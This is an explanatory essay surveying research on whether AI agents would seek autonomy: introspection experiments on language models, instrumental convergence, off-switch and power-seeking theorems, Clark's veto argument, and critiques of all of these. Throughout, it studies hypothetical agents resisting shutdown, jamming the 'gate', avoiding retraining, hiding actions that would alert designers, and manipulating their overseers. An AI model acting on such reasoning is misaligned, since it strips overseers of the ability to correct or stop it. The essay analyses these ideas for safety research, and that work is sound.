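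These abilities were unreliable. Opus 4.1 missed most planted thoughts. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the pattern. He warns that the mechanism could be shallow and that planting thoughts is unlike anything that happens in ordinary use. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.1, and Lindsey expected that introspection might improve as models did.

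*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looked for the mechanism in models whose inner workings are open to inspection, testing 500 concepts, mainly on Google's Gemma3-27B. It found that the model answers "no" by default and that certain internal features sustain this answer. Features earlier in the network respond to a planted pattern and suppress the ones that sustain the "no". Noticing a disturbance and naming it relied on largely different parts of the network.

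The model could also detect more planted thoughts than it usually reported. With thoughts planted at a lower strength, removing the internal direction associated with refusing requests raised its detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3 per cent. The researchers suspect that training a model to deny having thoughts also suppresses accurate reports of planted ones. A model's denial that it notices anything is therefore weak evidence that it does not monitor itself.

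### Whether other agents taught them

Lindsey found that models trained only to predict text did no better than chance at this task, so something in later training brings the ability out. The Gemma study could trace the source further because the makers of a model called OLMo had published copies of it from successive stages of training.

OLMo learned to predict text and then to imitate good answers, but it still couldn't tell whether a thought had been planted. That ability appeared at the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which gives a model two answers to the same request and trains it to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers then took the copy from before DPO and trained it further in several ways.

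| Further training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Preference pairs (standard DPO) | +14.4 |
| Preference pairs, shuffled | +0.6 |
| Imitation of the preferred answers only | −13.5 |
| Preference pairs, reversed | −21.8 |

A negative figure means that the model claimed to detect a thought more often when there was none than when there was one. The contrast between a better and a worse answer seems to matter most. The topic of the training data mattered much less, since training on any single kind of data produced some ability to detect thoughts, and leaving out any one kind did not remove it.

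Preference training is social only in the sense that the model learns which answers a judge prefers. The answer pairs are fixed in advance and don't react to what the model does. This isn't multi-agent training, because the model has no other agents to outguess or coordinate with. Other agents in training therefore appear to be unnecessary, at least for detecting planted thoughts.

Someone who favours the social view could point out that these models had already been trained on an enormous amount of human conversation. Gemma was also most reliable in its usual role as an assistant talking to a user. When the question was posed as a story, it began to report thoughts that weren't there. Social exchange might have provided the basis for self-monitoring long before preference training drew on it.

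*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) raises the same possibility for reasoning. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train open models on an arithmetic game and on identifying misinformation, rewarding only correct answers in the right format. The models' reasoning still came to resemble a conversation, in which they questioned themselves and switched perspective. Models first trained on dialogue improved in accuracy faster than those first trained on monologue, particularly early in reinforcement learning.

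Vygotsky would have expected inner dialogue to help with hard problems. But the models developed it while working alone, and their partners, if any, were the people whose conversations they were trained on. A model that questions its own arithmetic is also checking its answer, which it could do without any interest in who set the problem.

None of these three studies compared models that trained alone with otherwise identical models that trained among partners or rivals. Researchers could run that comparison by planting the same concepts in both groups after training. Until someone does, the evidence that language models have limited self-monitoring is much stronger than the evidence that social training caused it.

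### From knowing one's goals to changing them

Even if an agent knows a good deal about itself, however it learned this, the argument still depends on it wanting to govern itself. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, defends the related possibility that an AI could have "full autonomy", meaning that it decides what its own goal will be. Philosophers often mean more by autonomy than working without help, and Immanuel Kant described it as giving oneself the law.

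The standard view, held by Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky among others, is that a rational agent would never change its terminal goal, because it judges every action by the goal it has now. A forager that values food would refuse to start valuing stones instead, because it would foresee its food store ending up empty. The agent would have a reason to change its terminal goal only if the change served a higher goal, and by definition no goal ranks above a terminal one.

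Totschnig calls this the finality argument, and he admits that two natural objections to it fall short. The first is that people change their deepest goals, as when a political activist gives up the cause for her family. Defenders reply that evolution left people with competing drives, so the activist never had a single terminal goal to change. The second is that reconsidering one's goals is part of being intelligent. Defenders reply that this projects a human trait onto machines.

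His own objection is that an agent's goals depend on its understanding of the world. Bostrom imagined a superintelligent AI that sets out to make as many paper clips as possible and converts the universe into them. The philosopher Steve Petersen asked whether one of these objects would still be a paper clip once there was no paper left and no one to clip it. If the AI decided that it wouldn't, it would have reason to stop. Defining the goal in technical terms postpones the problem, because the terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. A chemist told today to collect phlogiston, a substance earlier chemists believed in, would have to decide what the order meant.

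A defender can reply that the AI still has the same goal and merely understands it better. Totschnig answers that nobody can predict how a very capable agent will reinterpret its goal, so in practice the agent will determine the goal for itself. This probably does make the agent less predictable. But a forager that stops gathering some berries after learning they are poisonous has also reinterpreted its goal of gathering food. Its designers would welcome the change, and nothing it learned gives it a reason to jam the gate.

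Totschnig considers his other point incontrovertible. An AI with a general understanding of the world would understand its own make-up and history, and what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if some value or principle supports it. It would therefore adopt goals that seemed valid in light of the values it recognised, and treat arbitrary ones as moot.

But an agent could know all this and keep the same goals. People who learn that evolution gave them a taste for sugar, for reasons that no longer apply, don't lose the taste. A forager might discover that its designers chose food as its goal on a whim, and still want food. It would give up the goal for lack of support only if it already cared whether its goals had support. Totschnig expects that concern to come with general intelligence. Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any terminal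 goal, so on his view an intelligent agent might or might not have the concern.

Social training could lead an agent to question its own goals, although Totschnig doesn't suggest this. Frith notes that explicit metacognition lets people reflect on their behaviour and justify it to others. An agent whose partners kept asking why it had acted as it did might learn to ask itself the same question, and eventually to ask why it has the goals it does. This is perhaps the best way to connect the social theories to Totschnig's argument. But it is speculative, and the agent might reach an answer that favours its designers. If it asked why it should let people correct it, it might conclude that its own judgement was unproven and that they had good reason to keep that power.

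Choosing one's own goals is also different from resisting control. A fully autonomous agent could decide to serve its designers and accept their control, and an agent that would never change its own goal could still resist control to keep anyone else from changing it.

### A motive or only an ability

Suppose an agent's goal is to follow instructions, and its designers tell it to pick ripe fruit, leave unripe fruit and stop when the gate opens. It judges 100 fruits a day. It misjudges 5 per cent of the 60 it sees in daylight, which is 3 mistakes, and 30 per cent of the 40 it sees at dusk, which is 12 more.

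The agent then learns to monitor itself. It notices that its judgements at dusk are poor, and leaves those 40 fruits for the designers to check. If they check accurately, only the 3 daylight mistakes remain. It also notices that it tends to finish picking the fruit in hand after the gate opens, and trains itself to let go at once. Self-monitoring has made it more corrigible, and it does its job better because it gives the designers more say over its work and stops sooner when they want it to.

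The same skill would also help a very different agent, one that strongly values keeping the designers out. By tracking its own behaviour, it could work out which actions alert them and avoid those actions until it was ready to shut them out. Lindsey suggests that introspection might make language models' reasoning more transparent and, more speculatively, that it might support more advanced deception. Self-monitoring makes either agent more effective, but it doesn't explain why one wants to follow instructions and the other wants to be left alone.

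The social theories are at least as consistent with an obedient agent as with one that seeks autonomy. According to Heyes and colleagues, much of the value of explicit metacognition comes from helping people make decisions together. When someone admits to being unsure, the group can rely on a person who saw more clearly. If AI systems learned self-monitoring through such exchanges, they would have practised handing over control when they were likely to be wrong.

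A defender of the argument can still reply that all monitoring needs a standard, since an error is a departure from one. An agent may begin by checking itself against its instructions. If its training mostly rewards it for finishing what it has planned, it could come to check itself against its own plans instead. It would then treat a new instruction from its designers as a disturbance to undo. Lindsey's forced "bread" answer shows that a model can sometimes recognise an output as not its own. To resist interference, the model would also have to want its own output to prevail, and Lindsey didn't find that it did.

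In this version of the argument, self-monitoring helps create the wish for autonomy, but only because training replaced the designers' standard with the agent's own. Researchers could test whether this has happened by changing an agent's instructions halfway through a task. An agent that monitors itself against its instructions should start correcting itself when it departs from the new ones. If it has come to rely on its own plan, it will keep returning to the old task and treat each return as a correction.

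## The case that almost any goal makes autonomy useful

An agent could come to want its freedom if it has a goal and enough foresight to see that it can't pursue the goal once somebody has switched it off. It needn't have learned to value freedom in training, or know much about itself. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, using a robot that plays chess. He wrote that unless its designers take special care, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources regardless of the danger to anyone else. These behaviours follow from having a goal and working out how to achieve it, even though nobody programs them in. Omohundro later condensed the argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), writing that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it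 plays no chess while it is off.

Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He expected an advanced system to protect itself, acquire resources and preserve its goals. He also expected any goal-seeking system to model and improve its own operation, which would make self-monitoring useful even to an agent that had never encountered another agent.

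In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith argues that power helps with most objectives, so a system pursuing a bad one will by default have an incentive to gain power. Some critics object that humans seek power only because evolution selected for it. Carlsmith replies that the argument doesn't depend on AI systems being like humans.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument its general form, the instrumental convergence thesis. Even if an AI wanted only to count the grains of sand on a beach or calculate the digits of pi, he argues, we could predict some of its behaviour, because certain things would help with nearly any goal. The prediction should be more reliable for more intelligent agents, since they are more likely to notice what would help. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He observes that most people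 have good reason to file a tax return without having a drive to do it.

### Stopping, redirecting and correcting

Two of Bostrom's convergent goals cover most of autonomy, though autonomy itself is not on his list. The first is self-preservation. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve that goal if it continues to exist, so it has a reason to prevent others from stopping it. The second is goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's present terminal goals. The forager that would refuse to start valuing stones has the same reason to prevent its designers from retraining it.

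Bostrom considers goal-content integrity, or keeping one's goals unchanged, more fundamental than survival for software, which can move between machines and copy itself exactly. If a forager has a hundred copies that share its goal, the designers would do little to hinder that goal by pausing one copy, but they could replace it by retraining them all.

Correction is different because it often helps an agent reach its goals. A forager that wants food will gather more after the designers point out which berries are poisonous. Bostrom limits his argument to terminal goals and expects an intelligent agent to routinely revise its other goals as it learns. The thesis therefore gives an agent a reason to resist some interference and welcome the rest.

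He also describes cases in which an agent would change even its terminal goals. Two foragers might both gain from sharing a patch, but neither can trust the other to keep the agreement. If one of them made keeping its promises a terminal goal and let the other inspect that goal, they could make the deal. When agents can read one another's goals, giving up some freedom may be the best way for an agent to get what it wants.

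### The off-switch calculation

How many goals favour staying on? Suppose the designers are about to switch the forager off for good. If it jams the gate, it can go to any one of three patches and remain there. Nobody knows what it values, so we give each of the four possible endings, being off and the three patches, a value drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. A tie then has probability zero, and each ending is equally likely to have the highest value. Being off is best with probability 1/4, and staying on is best with probability 3/4. With *n* patches,

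P(staying on is best) = *n* / (*n* + 1),

which is 75 per cent for *n* = 3 and 99 per cent for *n* = 99.

Counting gives the same answer. There are 24 ways to assign four different values to the four endings. Being off has the highest value in six of them, and a patch does in the other 18. The answer holds whatever the shape of the distribution, and even if the draws aren't independent, as long as every ending is equally likely to have the highest value.

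The result depends heavily on that last condition. Being off must be an ending like any other, one the agent neither especially likes nor dreads. The patches must also differ in ways the agent cares about. If the forager cares only about how much it eats, and all 99 patches hold the same amount, they are all worth the same to it, and staying on is best only half the time.

The forager must also be able to choose its patch, because staying on is valuable for the freedom to pick the best one. If it ended up in a patch at random, staying on would be worth the average value of the patches. For a symmetric distribution, such as one that makes every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, that average would beat the value of being off exactly half the time, however many patches there are.

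The calculation also leaves out the drawbacks of jamming the gate and any objection the agent might have to doing so. Above all, it assumes that nobody chose the agent's goal. Designers try to instil particular goals, so 99 per cent is the share of goals in an imaginary collection that favour staying on, not the chance that a real system will resist shutdown.

### Power as the average value of one's options

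*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) extends this reasoning from a single choice to whole environments. It uses Markov decision processes, which consist of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function gives every state a number. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward *t* steps away count for only γ*ᵗ* of its value. An optimal policy earns the highest possible total discounted reward.

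They define the POWER of a state as how well an agent could do from there, on average over many reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *s* is the state, *R* is a reward function drawn from a chosen distribution, *V*\* is the highest discounted total reward the agent could earn under *R* starting from *s*, and E is the average over that distribution. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent receives that reward just for being in *s*. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

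Suppose the forager is at the gate, γ is 0.9, and one draw makes the three patches worth 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 per step. The best plan is to go to the last patch and stay. Excluding the reward for standing at the gate, this earns 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 8.1. Multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.9, the value of the best patch. An agent that is off stays off and gets whatever value the draw gives that state. If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the average is 0.75 at the gate and 0.5 once the agent is off, so the gate has more POWER than the off state.

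Turner and colleagues then ask which actions are optimal for "most" reward functions. They take any reward function and shuffle its values among the states in every possible way, which produces a family of functions. An action counts as optimal for "most" reward functions if, in every such family, it is optimal for at least as many functions as the alternative is.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that an action is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the alternative when the options it leads to include a copy of the alternative's options. Suppose a forager at a gate can go left to one patch or right to a similar patch with another beyond it, and can't come back from either side. If some reward function makes going left best, swapping the values of the left patch and the nearer right patch makes going right best. Each reward function that favors left therefore has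 a counterpart that favors right, and the extra patch makes right best for some reward functions that have no such counterpart. This holds at any discount rate, and the right side also has more POWER for most distributions over reward functions.

Real environments seldom contain such exact copies. Turner and colleagues prove a result with weaker conditions for agents that care only about their average reward over unlimited time, because all that matters for these agents is where they could end up. Shutdown is a state with no exit. If the agent can also reach at least two other states in which it could remain forever, ending up somewhere other than shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. They apply this to Pac-Man, treating the "game over" screen as a state with no exit. Avoiding immediate death is optimal for most reward functions, although most of them look nothing like the game's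 own scoring.

These theorems concern perfect agents in finite worlds that they can observe completely. "Most" also counts every shuffled function equally, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers are likelier to specify some functions than others. They also conjecture that agents which care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that they give no extended argument for this step.

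### Extending the result to trained agents

No trained system is a perfect agent. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, found similar tendencies in a range of decision procedures, including some that learn from their environment and choose imperfectly. These procedures are all retargetable, meaning that changing their target changes what they choose. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner notes that useful training methods are often retargetable. For example, the same learning algorithm can train an agent to forage or to play chess, depending on what its designers reward.

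Training also narrows the goals an agent might have, so a theorem about all possible goals might not apply to the ones that remain. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) addresses this by considering only the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training. Its example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. An agent that wants the coin and one that wants to reach the end would have behaved identically. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

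Krakovna and Kramar then suppose that the agent is in a new state, where it can accept shutdown or continue. The agent never visited any of the states ahead during training, so training did not constrain how much it values them. If one goal that fits the training makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the value of shutdown with the value of a state the agent can keep returning to gives another goal that fits equally well. Under the new goal, the agent avoids shutdown because it can receive the higher value repeatedly, whereas it would receive the value of shutdown only once.

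If there are *n* such places, every goal that leads the agent to accept shutdown has *n* counterparts that lead it to avoid shutdown. So at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown. This is the same fraction as in the off-switch calculation, applied here only to goals that fit the training. More places count when the agent is more patient, because a patient agent gives more weight to repeated visits.

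The proof assumes that the agent acquires a goal at all, and that training picks this goal at random from those that fit. It also assumes finitely many states and actions, no negative rewards, an agent that gives enough weight to the future, and a new situation from which the agent can't reach any state it met in training.

The random pick and the complete novelty are the hardest of these assumptions to accept. A forager that learned to value food in one valley would probably look for food in the next, but a random pick could just as easily make it value bare rock. Shutdown also has to be new to the forager. If the designers had often switched it off during training and rewarded it for complying, many of the swapped goals would no longer fit its behaviour. The theorem shows that training without shutdown doesn't determine how an agent will respond to it, and that more of the goals the agent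 could have learned would lead it to stay on. Krakovna and Kramar present their assumptions as simplifications and ask for research into how likely they are to hold.

### Power without rewards

All these theorems describe an agent that adds up rewards step by step. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) drops that assumption and lets the agent rank final outcomes in any way. The agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. Each plan it could follow gives every outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries.

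Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by drawing its values at random under three conditions. The draw must treat every outcome alike, it must not rule out any pattern of values, and the agent must value some outcomes more than others. The agent then chooses the option with the highest expected value.

Suppose the forager's store will end the season full, half full or empty. If the forager is switched off, the chances of these outcomes are 20, 30 and 50 per cent. If it stays on, it can do nothing and leave those chances unchanged, or work and change them to 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Staying on therefore keeps the option it would have if switched off and adds another. Tarsney proves that in a case like this, an agent with randomly drawn values is more likely than not to choose the larger set of options.

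The result is stronger if the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, because the agent can then shift the odds towards whichever outcome it prefers. For example, a forager that wanted an empty store could scatter the food. Tarsney proves that when the larger set extends this way, the agent will almost surely choose it, whatever the agent's values. Two further definitions compare sets after relabelling the outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues shuffle rewards. Under the more demanding one, the agent is still more likely to choose more power, but this is no longer guaranteed.

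An agent might also take risks to gain power. Suppose the forager values a full store at 1, a half-full one at 0.5 and an empty one at 0. Being off is worth 0.35 to it and working is worth 0.75. If it tries to jam the gate and fails, the designers will empty the store. Trying is worthwhile if the chance of failure is below about 53 per cent, because a 47 per cent chance of getting 0.75 is worth about 0.35, the same as being off.

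The theorem applies to survival only if an agent that stays on can bring about whatever would have happened had it been off, which Tarsney admits is an idealisation. Designers can deliberately break this condition, for example by filling the forager's store only while it is paused. Being paused then gives the forager something it can't get by staying on and doing nothing. Neither set of options contains the other, so Tarsney's two simplest results no longer apply.

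Tarsney also assumes that the agent maximises expected value and is certain its values won't change. An agent might dislike seizing power in itself, and if that dislike were strong enough, there would be no guarantee that it would seek power. Tarsney replies that someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals should think it equally likely to like seizing power in itself, so agents might still tend to seek power. Tarsney also proves that the theorems leave many pairs of options unranked. They predict most about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-total control, which would be attractive on almost any set of values.

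### Human override as a cost

Survival is only part of autonomy, since people can also redirect an agent or limit what it does without shutting it down. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) treats all three as a veto and argues that, for a wide class of goals, the possibility of a veto is a disadvantage to the agent.

The argument begins with a goal that takes time, and that the agent can achieve only if it keeps running and keeps the goal. People can stop or change the agent at any point. The agent also holds its goal as "settled", by which Clark means that it sees no corrective value in being overridden. It doesn't expect an intervention to teach it anything about its goal or to catch a mistake it would otherwise make. Finally, the goal must be one that the agent could achieve without human beings existing and doing well. If *X* is how much the agent expects to achieve when nobody intervenes,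 *v* the probability that somebody does, and *L* the average loss when that happens, then

expected achievement = *X* − *vL*.

Suppose a forager would gather 100 items if undisturbed, but there is a 0.2 probability that its designers intervene, which would reduce its total by 40. It can expect to gather 100 − (0.2 × 40) = 92 items. If the probability fell to 0.1, it could expect 96. The same calculation applies to an agent that wants stones or mathematical proofs. Clark doesn't average over possible goals, so objections to drawing goals at random don't affect this argument.

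Clark concedes that the claim, once its conditions are stated, is "nearly analytic", meaning that it almost follows from the definitions. Its importance therefore depends on how many agents meet the conditions, and the requirement that the goal be settled is demanding. If the forager sometimes poisoned its whole store by mistake, it would still lose 40 items to an intervention, but the intervention would prevent an average loss of 60. The prospect of intervention would then be worth 0.2 × 20 = 4 items to the forager, giving it a reason to keep the gate working. An agent unsure of what its designers want has a similar reason to let them overrule it. Clark accepts both exceptions and says that researchers dispute how common settled goals are in practice. Nobody has tested whether AI systems are settled about their own competence.

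Clark also assumes that the agent can compare any two outcomes. This excludes agents deliberately built with gaps in their preferences, a design the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed as a way to make shutdown safe.

Even a settled agent need not resist a veto. Clark lists four possible responses: complying with it, becoming too useful to switch off, influencing the people who hold it, and removing it. The agent's choice depends on the resources each requires. Suppose the forager can halve the probability that the designers intervene by spending 3 items on winning them over. If that probability is 0.2, halving it saves 4 items on average, which is more than the forager spends. If it is 0.1, halving it saves only 2. A failed attempt could also provoke a harsher intervention. An agent that people already trust may therefore do best by complying, and Clark accepts that the argument shows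 an incentive exists but doesn't predict how an agent will behave.

Clark's most distinctive claim is that an agent whose goal really is human welfare may have a reason to manage the people who can override it, even though it has no reason to destroy humanity. If a hundred overseers are responsible for a system that serves a hundred million people, a goal that adds up everyone's welfare will give very little weight to the overseers' loss of independence. The agent could therefore conclude that the benefits of manipulating them outweigh the harm. This incentive disappears if the goal forbids violating anyone's autonomy, or if it counts living under an AI that nobody controls as a loss to everyone. Designers who want to preserve human control would have to make it part of the goal, since care for people's welfare might not be enough.

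### What the thesis requires of an agent

These arguments apply only if the agent's goal extends beyond the moment when somebody might stop it. A chess robot that cares only about the current game has no reason to object if its owner turns it off after checkmate. Ngo and colleagues accordingly link power-seeking to goals with a broad scope. The agent must also be able to plan, so that it can connect what happens today with its effects next week, and it must know that people can stop it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* likewise predicts that the incentive will affect the behaviour of systems that plan using an awareness of their strategic situation.

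Turner's thesis describes a scenario much like Ngo's, in which agents trained together come to value survival, resources and coalitions. Turner calls it implausibly specific and uses it only as an illustration. In this scenario, the agents learn to value survival through training, so they don't have to deduce its value the way Omohundro's robot does.

An agent needs foresight to deduce that autonomy would help it reach its goal, and competing with rivals is a good way to learn foresight. A forager that looks only one step ahead will keep losing food to neighbours that look two steps ahead. Rivals that trap an agent or block its way can also teach it that others are able to stop it, though it might still not understand what being paused means if that never happened in training.

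Competition does less to give an agent long-term goals. Designers usually divide training into episodes and reset the world after each one. If an agent learns to forage in a field that resets every evening, caring about the next day brings it no extra reward, however fierce its competitors are. It might learn to protect its autonomy only until the end of each day. Longer episodes would reward it for planning further ahead, but they would do so even if it were trained alone.

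Subagents have even less reason to look ahead, because each gets a brief, returns a result and is finished. The orchestrator has more reason to than they do, because stopping it halfway through could waste its whole team's work, but its goal may still end with the project.

A language model can meet all these conditions without training among other agents. Long solitary projects reward planning and persistence, and the text it learns from says a lot about people switching machines off. A model that trained alone on month-long projects might therefore have more use for autonomy than a forager that fought rivals all day in a field that reset every evening.

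## The case that autonomy-seeking does not follow automatically

A model trained alone on month-long projects could benefit from autonomy and still never seek it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis. Goal Realization holds that certain things, such as power, would raise an agent's chance of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit holds that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Bostrom infers Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization. Thorstad thinks this inference is hasty, because agents have many goals and won't always sacrifice the rest to one. Money would help him get much of what he wants, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

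Thorstad mainly disputes a stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which says that many agents would pursue certain goals so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument that power-seeking AI threatens human existence depends on this claim, and he finds that neither the leading informal defence nor the theorems establish it.

One of Thorstad's objections is that Turner and colleagues needed to show that AI would try to disempower people, but argued instead that it would tend to avoid shutdown. This objection is much weaker when the question is whether AI would seek autonomy, because avoiding shutdown is most of what needs to be shown. Seeking autonomy requires much less than trying to disempower people. A forager that jams its gate has sought autonomy even if it has no goals outside its field.

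Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, draws much the same distinction and adds that pursuing something useful can have drawbacks. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take, and he might fail. Some people have answered that such drawbacks would be small for a superintelligent agent. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so calling it small already assumes something about the agent's desires. That seems too strong for some drawbacks, such as lost time. A gate that takes a minute to jam uses up less of a forager's time than one that takes all morning, whatever the forager would rather be doing.

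It is also unclear what it means to "promote" a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nate Sharadin argues that Bostrom's case for instrumental convergence needs an account of this, and doubts that the existing accounts support a dangerous version of the thesis.

### How wrong the goals would have to be

Thorstad expects almost any AI system to have slightly wrong goals, such as caring a little too much about people drinking green tea, but a flaw that small would be no reason to fear it. He argues that an agent would disempower people only if its goals were much more flawed. It might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, which he calls catastrophic underweighting. Or it might value something else so highly that the amount it could realistically get would outweigh that harm, which he calls rapid swamping.

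Swamping is the more troubling possibility for an agent with decent scruples. Suppose the forager values its designers' access to the field as much as 15 items of food. If it loses 9 items a season to their pauses, it leaves the gate alone. If it moves to a richer field where it loses 40, it jams the gate, although its regard for the designers hasn't changed. An agent could therefore respect control throughout training, when little was at stake, and stop respecting it later. Thorstad admits that he sometimes bends his own scruples, but says he wouldn't abandon them dramatically even for a great gain. An AI would need scruples that also hold when the gain is great.

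To illustrate how an AI's goals might go wrong, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad put this plan to the language model GPT-4o, which refused and responded that its aim would be to save lives and prevent suffering. He concludes that systems with this much moral understanding are less likely to exploit a badly worded goal.

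The evidence is thin, since a model's answer in a chat is weak evidence of what it would do if it could act. As Kokotajlo notes in *AI Goals Forecast* (2025), an AI can also understand what its developers intend without adopting it as a goal. Thorstad makes a stronger argument when he says that broad training should narrow the range of mistakes. The agent that kept collecting keys it had no use for was a simple system in a small world, and he points out that no known example of this kind comes close to a wish to disempower humanity. But a wish to finish a task without interruption would be a far smaller mistake, and broad training may not remove it.

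### What counting goals leaves out

The theorems about power count how many possible goals favour an action. To show what is wrong with this, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is linked to something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that entering it is at least as good as the alternatives for most reward functions.

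The off-switch calculation has the same weakness. With three patches and one off state, staying on is best for three quarters of randomly drawn goals. If the designers split the off state into nine dream rooms and let the forager choose among them, staying on is best for only a quarter of those goals, because just 3 of the 12 options are patches.

Defenders could accept this result, but the threat would then be easy to remove, since designers would only have to build Dreamland and teach their agents about it. Defenders could instead say that a sensible agent would see the rooms as much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but it gives up the method of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive.

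A defender can still reply that people train AI systems on tasks in the outside world, so differences between patches will matter to those systems, unlike differences between dream rooms. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on a claim about what training produces, and the counting arguments were supposed to work without one.

Thorstad also objects to judging what an agent will do from shuffled versions of its values. One of his imaginary agents values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most ways of shuffling these numbers among the states produce an agent that avoids shutdown, but the original agent will still shut down. The shuffled versions matter only if it could easily have turned out like one of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He could also blackmail or murder her, and each added crime increases the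 number of shuffled versions that favour crime but barely changes the chance that he will commit one.

Krakovna and Kramar partly answered this objection by counting only goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training. But they still assumed that training picks among those goals at random, and Thorstad argues that a capable learner in reasonably well-chosen surroundings doesn't acquire its values that way.

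### Three biases

Gallow grants Bostrom the assumption that an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and imagines a perfectly rational agent, Sia, whose desires are chosen this way. If two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour one and infinitely many favour the other. When Sia faces a single choice between two actions, with no later choices to make, each is equally likely to suit her better. Gallow concludes that people should not think Sia more likely than not to make choices that promote her own survival, or to acquire resources.

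The forager that stays on for 75 per cent of goals seems to contradict Gallow, but if it stays on, it still has to choose which patch to go to. Gallow does find a bias towards choices that leave an agent more choices later. He distinguishes this from a bias towards survival or power, although the two can coincide, as they do in the off-switch calculation. He argues that disempowering people might even close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

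Sia is also biased towards keeping its present desires, as Bostrom expected, and towards actions that leave less to chance. Suppose a forager can go to a patch whose contents it knows, or to either of two others where a coin toss decides between two possible finds. All five possible finds differ, and we draw their values independently from the same normal distribution. The known patch is best about 37 per cent of the time, and each gamble about 32 per cent. A gamble averages two values, so it is less likely than the known patch to be either the best option or the worst.

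In an online exchange about his paper, Gallow explained that these biases can oppose each other. An action that opens up more choices can begin more plans, so the best plan is more likely to start with it. But plans for gaining power tend to be less predictable, which counts against them. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in the decision under discussion.

Clark's veto argument doesn't assume that desires are drawn at random, so Gallow's results don't refute it. It also uses two of the biases Gallow found, towards keeping one's desires and towards having more choices later. But Clark concedes to Gallow that the argument doesn't show how large the incentive is.

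### Options that power cannot rank

Even a perfectly rational agent that gives up nothing to gain power may have no clearly more powerful option to choose. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict which one an agent with unknown values will choose. The proof uses a pair of options that is easy to reproduce with a forager.

The forager will end the season in one of four valleys. One option lets it rule out one valley of its choice and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it choose one valley to have a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. The table shows the average value of each option to two foragers with different tastes.

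| The forager's values | Rule out one valley | Favour one valley |
|---|---|---|
| Three valleys worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One valley worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A forager that is easy to please wants to avoid the one valley it would dislike, while one that is hard to please wants the best chance of reaching the one valley it would like. They may therefore choose different options, and neither option gives more power in a sense that would predict both choices.

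Choices about autonomy could have the same form. Suppose designers rescue an agent from its worst mistakes but don't let it try its boldest plans. Their supervision then resembles ruling out a valley, and an agent that finds most outcomes acceptable might prefer to stay supervised.

In reply to his own result, Tarsney argues that near-total control would beat both options, because an agent with that much power could go to whichever valley it preferred. He expects the thesis to predict much less in a world of many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out things an agent might want, such as a quiet life.

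### Whether an agent must protect its goals

Gallow's bias towards keeping one's desires gives an agent a reason to resist retraining. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, but not to preserve those goals. An agent that gives up a goal fails to pursue it only after the goal is no longer its own, so it never neglects a goal it has. They claim only that abandoning a goal wouldn't be instrumentally irrational, and don't predict that AI systems will do so.

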